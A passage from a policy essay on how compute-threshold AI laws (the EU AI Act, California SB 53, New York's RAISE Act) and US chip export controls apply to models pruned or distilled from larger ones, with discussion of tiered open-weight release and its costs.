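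New York briefly had a rule aimed at derived models. The first version of its RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, covered models made from a frontier model by "knowledge distillation" if the computing for the distillation cost more than $5 million. According to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026), this meant using a larger model or its output to train a smaller one with similar capabilities. NVIDIA's pruning method would fit that description. Sheared LLaMA, which was trained without a teacher model, would not, and neither would a model pruned only by removing some of its experts.

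The $5 million floor would have excluded nearly everything anyway. At the rental price used earlier, $5 million buys 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Even the three Ministral 3 models together would have cost at most about $2.7 million.

Hochul signed an amended version on 27 March 2026 that dropped the distillation clause. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) takes effect on 1 January 2027 and has almost the same definitions as California's law, including the phrase about compute that the person "has used". Removing the distillation clause changed little for people who prune models, because the clause would rarely have applied to them, but it made more difference to large-scale distillation.

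| Law | Main threshold | Does the parent's compute count? | Duties for an outsider who uses 1 per cent of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²³ FLOP for general-purpose models, 10²⁵ for systemic risk | Yes, for the 10²⁵ threshold; unclear for 10²³ | None, unless the Commission finds a significant change |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | Probably, for the model | Almost certainly none |
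| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 10²⁶ operations | Probably, for the model | Almost certainly none |

### Duties on the parent

Puri's objection to rules like these is that small models can already do harm while using far too little compute to attract attention. In a 2024 paper on governing AI proliferation, Edward Kembery argued more broadly that current governance assumes powerful AI needs large computing facilities, and that smaller open models, which are easier to modify and to train unnoticed, would undermine this assumption. Pruning is an obvious example, because the compute a regulator might observe is about a hundredth of what produced the model's abilities.

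Defenders of compute thresholds can answer that the thresholds were never meant to catch every capable model. California's legislators wrote that they wanted to track the frontier "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". On this view, the model to examine is the parent. If its developer has tested it properly and found that releasing it would be safe even if users remove its safeguards, a weaker model pruned from it should be safe too. The EU guidelines reason similarly. They justify holding those who heavily modify a model responsible partly on the grounds that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such large changes will affect systemic risk, which implies that the provider should foresee the effects of smaller changes.

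The US state laws also tie a developer's duties for the parent model to its release. Both define deploying a model as making it available to others for purposes that include modification and copying, so publishing a frontier model's weights counts. The developer must publish a transparency report by the time it deploys the model, and if its annual revenue exceeds $500 million, the report must summarize its assessment of catastrophic risks. Under the agreement on which Governor Hochul signed the first version of New York's law, a developer that reports an incident involving someone else's modified version of its model may explain the limits of what it knows, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

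This answer is persuasive for a derived model that is weaker than a well-tested parent. It works less well in three situations.

The parent model may itself be below the threshold, so that no special duties exist to cover its descendants. Llama 3.1 8B took less than a hundredth of California's 10²⁶ operations. Much larger open mixture-of-experts (MoE) models can also fall short. Qwen3-Coder-480B, for example, uses 35 billion parameters per token. Training such a model on 36 trillion tokens, as many as Qwen 3 used, would take 6 × 35 billion × 36 trillion, or 7.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below even the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Reaching 10²⁶ would take about 480 trillion tokens. The Commission could still designate such a model if it were capable enough, but the two US states have no equivalent power.

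The parent model may come from a foreign developer. The AI Act covers anyone who places a model on the EU market, wherever they are, and uploading it to a public site that Europeans can use counts. If a foreign developer clearly excludes the EU, a company that builds the model into a product there becomes its provider instead. New York's law covers models that someone develops, deploys or operates in the state, while California's doesn't mention territory. So these laws often apply to foreign developers, but enforcing them against a company with no European office or American customers is harder, and a fine can't undo the release of the weights. The company's own government may not have required the same tests. Özcan and colleagues note that China's 2023 rules on generative AI apply to open and closed models but focus on matters such as content control, intellectual property and user rights.

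The hardest case is a derived model that surpasses its parent. Ministral 3 beat its parent at mathematics, and NVIDIA's version of gpt-oss-120B slightly outscored the original, in both cases probably because of extra training. A risk assessment of the parent might miss an ability that only appeared later. Compute is a poor indicator of this risk, because a modest amount of well-chosen training can add a lot in one area. The EU guidelines give the Commission some discretion, since the test is whether capabilities changed significantly and the one-third figure is only indicative. The Commission would still have to learn that the derived model existed and then test it.

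Modifications can also accumulate. If five unrelated developers modify the same model in turn, each using a tenth of its original training compute, none comes near the one-third threshold, although together they have used half. The guidelines don't specify how to treat such a chain.

California's law allows for the possibility that thresholds will stop being enough. Its preamble says that models behind the frontier "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in future and that more legislation may then be needed. The state's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, taking into account whether outsiders can verify that a model is covered. Lowering the threshold to try to catch pruning would be a bad use of this review. Even a limit of 10²² operations would miss the Llama derivative, and it would cover a great deal of ordinary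 academic work.

### Deciding what to release

Once the parent's weights are public, nobody can control who prunes them. Pruning requires few chips and no permission, and regulators have no routine way to observe it. The only point of control is therefore the decision to publish the parent.

Özcan and colleagues propose a tiered approach, in which developers open a model only as far as they can show is safe, by making precise safety claims and supporting them with evidence. Evaluators would test the model against specific threats, and government institutes would set the levels of risk at which release should stop. If the model passed, the developer could release its weights openly. Otherwise, access would remain restricted in some form.

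Such tests should cover what others could make from the weights on a small budget. Pruning is cheap enough for evaluators to prune and retrain a model before its release and test the result. They would probably learn more from fine-tuning the full model on dangerous material, which is the stronger attack, but trying both would also show whether a dangerous ability survives in a version small enough to run on an ordinary computer.

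A large weakness of tiered release is that it needs nearly every capable developer to take part. Özcan and colleagues give an example from 2025. Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4 might carry a high risk of helping with biological and other weapons, and kept it closed, as it had all its others. DeepSeek published the weights of its updated R1, which scored higher than Opus 4 on combined benchmarks. Those benchmarks don't measure weapons risk, so R1 may have been less dangerous, but there was no common standard for comparing them. OpenAI delayed its planned open-weight model to run more safety tests, then released it as gpt-oss, which other developers have pruned repeatedly. If one company withholds a dangerous model and another publishes a similar one a few months later, the first company has only delayed people who want a model to prune.

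Licences are weaker still. A developer could forbid people to prune its model or require them to repeat its safety tests. Companies with customers and lawyers would mostly obey, but anonymous users would not. Özcan and colleagues point to reports that Meta's models had been used for Chinese military purposes although the licence prohibited it. EU law also discourages strict licences. To get the open-source exemption from the documentation duty, a developer must let anybody modify the model and pass on the result, so a developer that banned pruning would lose the exemption. Licences may still include proportionate limits on uses that seriously threaten public safety.

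Safeguards built in before release can do more than a licence, especially if the developer filters the training data instead of relying on refusals. The EU's voluntary code of practice recognises that developers can hardly monitor open models after release, and encourages them to focus on safeguards and documentation beforehand.

### What restrictions would cost

A cautious release policy could eliminate some benefits of openness. The clearest is research, since outside groups needed the weights to show that pruned models lose mathematical ability or refuse fewer harmful requests. Openness also helps competition. Multiverse apparently built its best-known models from other companies' weights, and the Bielik project used Mistral 7B to make a good Polish-language model. Open weights also let a hospital or law firm that can't send its records to an outside company run a pruned model on its own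 machines.

The economic value is harder to estimate. Özcan and colleagues cite studies estimating that open-source software adds about 2.2 per cent to national economies in the long run, and that open science is worth €65 billion to €95 billion a year to the EU economy. They admit that evidence about open-weight AI itself is limited. These figures suggest that openness can be valuable, but they don't show how much anyone would lose if a few of the most powerful models stayed closed.

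Most of the benefits of pruning don't depend on having the strongest parent models. Bielik started from a seven-billion-parameter model, and nearly all the research used models well behind the frontier. Withholding only models that failed serious tests for dangerous abilities would therefore leave most of this work untouched. It would hurt competition more, since companies like Multiverse want the best parent they can get. A blanket restriction on open weights would be much harder to justify on the evidence about pruning, because pruning adds little to what a malicious user can already do with the parent.

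### Pruning and the distillation dispute

In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). The accusation concerns output distillation (training on another model's answers), a different technique from pruning, although both produce a capable model from someone else's work.

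The main difference between pruning open-weight models and distilling closed ones is consent. A company that publishes weights has chosen to let others alter them, within the licence. OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to their models' answers, and their terms forbid customers to use those answers to build competing models. Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) that distillation is common and not in itself illegal, and that Chinese officials had defended it as a standard technique. An unnamed US official called it the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap with US ones, but two people familiar with Chinese developers described it as one factor among several.

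The owner of a closed model can also look for customers who send suspicious numbers of questions and close their accounts, while the developer of an open model never learns who has pruned it. Much of the pruning described earlier went in the opposite direction from the alleged distillation, with American companies pruning models that Chinese companies had given away. NVIDIA pruned Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, and Lasby and colleagues at Cerebras pruned Moonshot's Kimi-K2.

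Under the EU's rules, someone who prunes a large model can have fewer duties than someone who trains a new model on its answers, even though the pruned model is closer to the dangerous original. Suppose a systemic-risk model took 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and two outsiders each use 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP to make a smaller model from it. The first prunes and retrains it. The original training compute counts towards the pruned model's total, which therefore exceeds the threshold for systemic risk, but the outsider has used only 1 per cent of that compute, too little to become the model's provider. The second trains a new model on the large model's answers. The compute used to train the large model doesn't count towards the new model's total, which falls below the threshold, but the outsider has developed a general-purpose model and so has the ordinary duties of a provider.

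### What chip controls can reach

US export controls limit which advanced chips Chinese companies can buy, but until recently they could rent the same chips in other countries. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

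Controls based on compute can't do much about pruning. The Llama derivation takes 9,900 H100-hours, or less than four weeks on 16 chips, and deleting experts can take minutes. A licensing system is unlikely to detect such small amounts of computing.

Output distillation is hardly more exposed to chip controls. Training a model that uses 35 billion parameters per token on ten billion tokens of another model's answers would take 2.1 × 10²¹ FLOP, or about 2,400 H100-hours. Most of the computation needed to produce the answers runs on the American company's own chips. But the student model has to be good already to learn much from so little text, and chip controls do affect the building of that base model. The 7.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP run in the earlier example would take about 8.5 million H100-hours, or five weeks on 10,000 chips.

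Pruning may even weaken the controls slightly. A company short of chips can prune its models to serve more text from the same machines, as NVIDIA did with Nemotron 3 Super. It can then use the chips it saves for training.

Miller and Lohn were therefore partly right in 2023 when they expected small open models to weaken export controls based on compute. The controls miss models pruned from larger ones, but they can still delay new large models to prune. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it completely loses remote access to advanced chips, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Since Moonshot publishes the weights of its best models, people in the United States and Europe who prune them would have to wait longer too.
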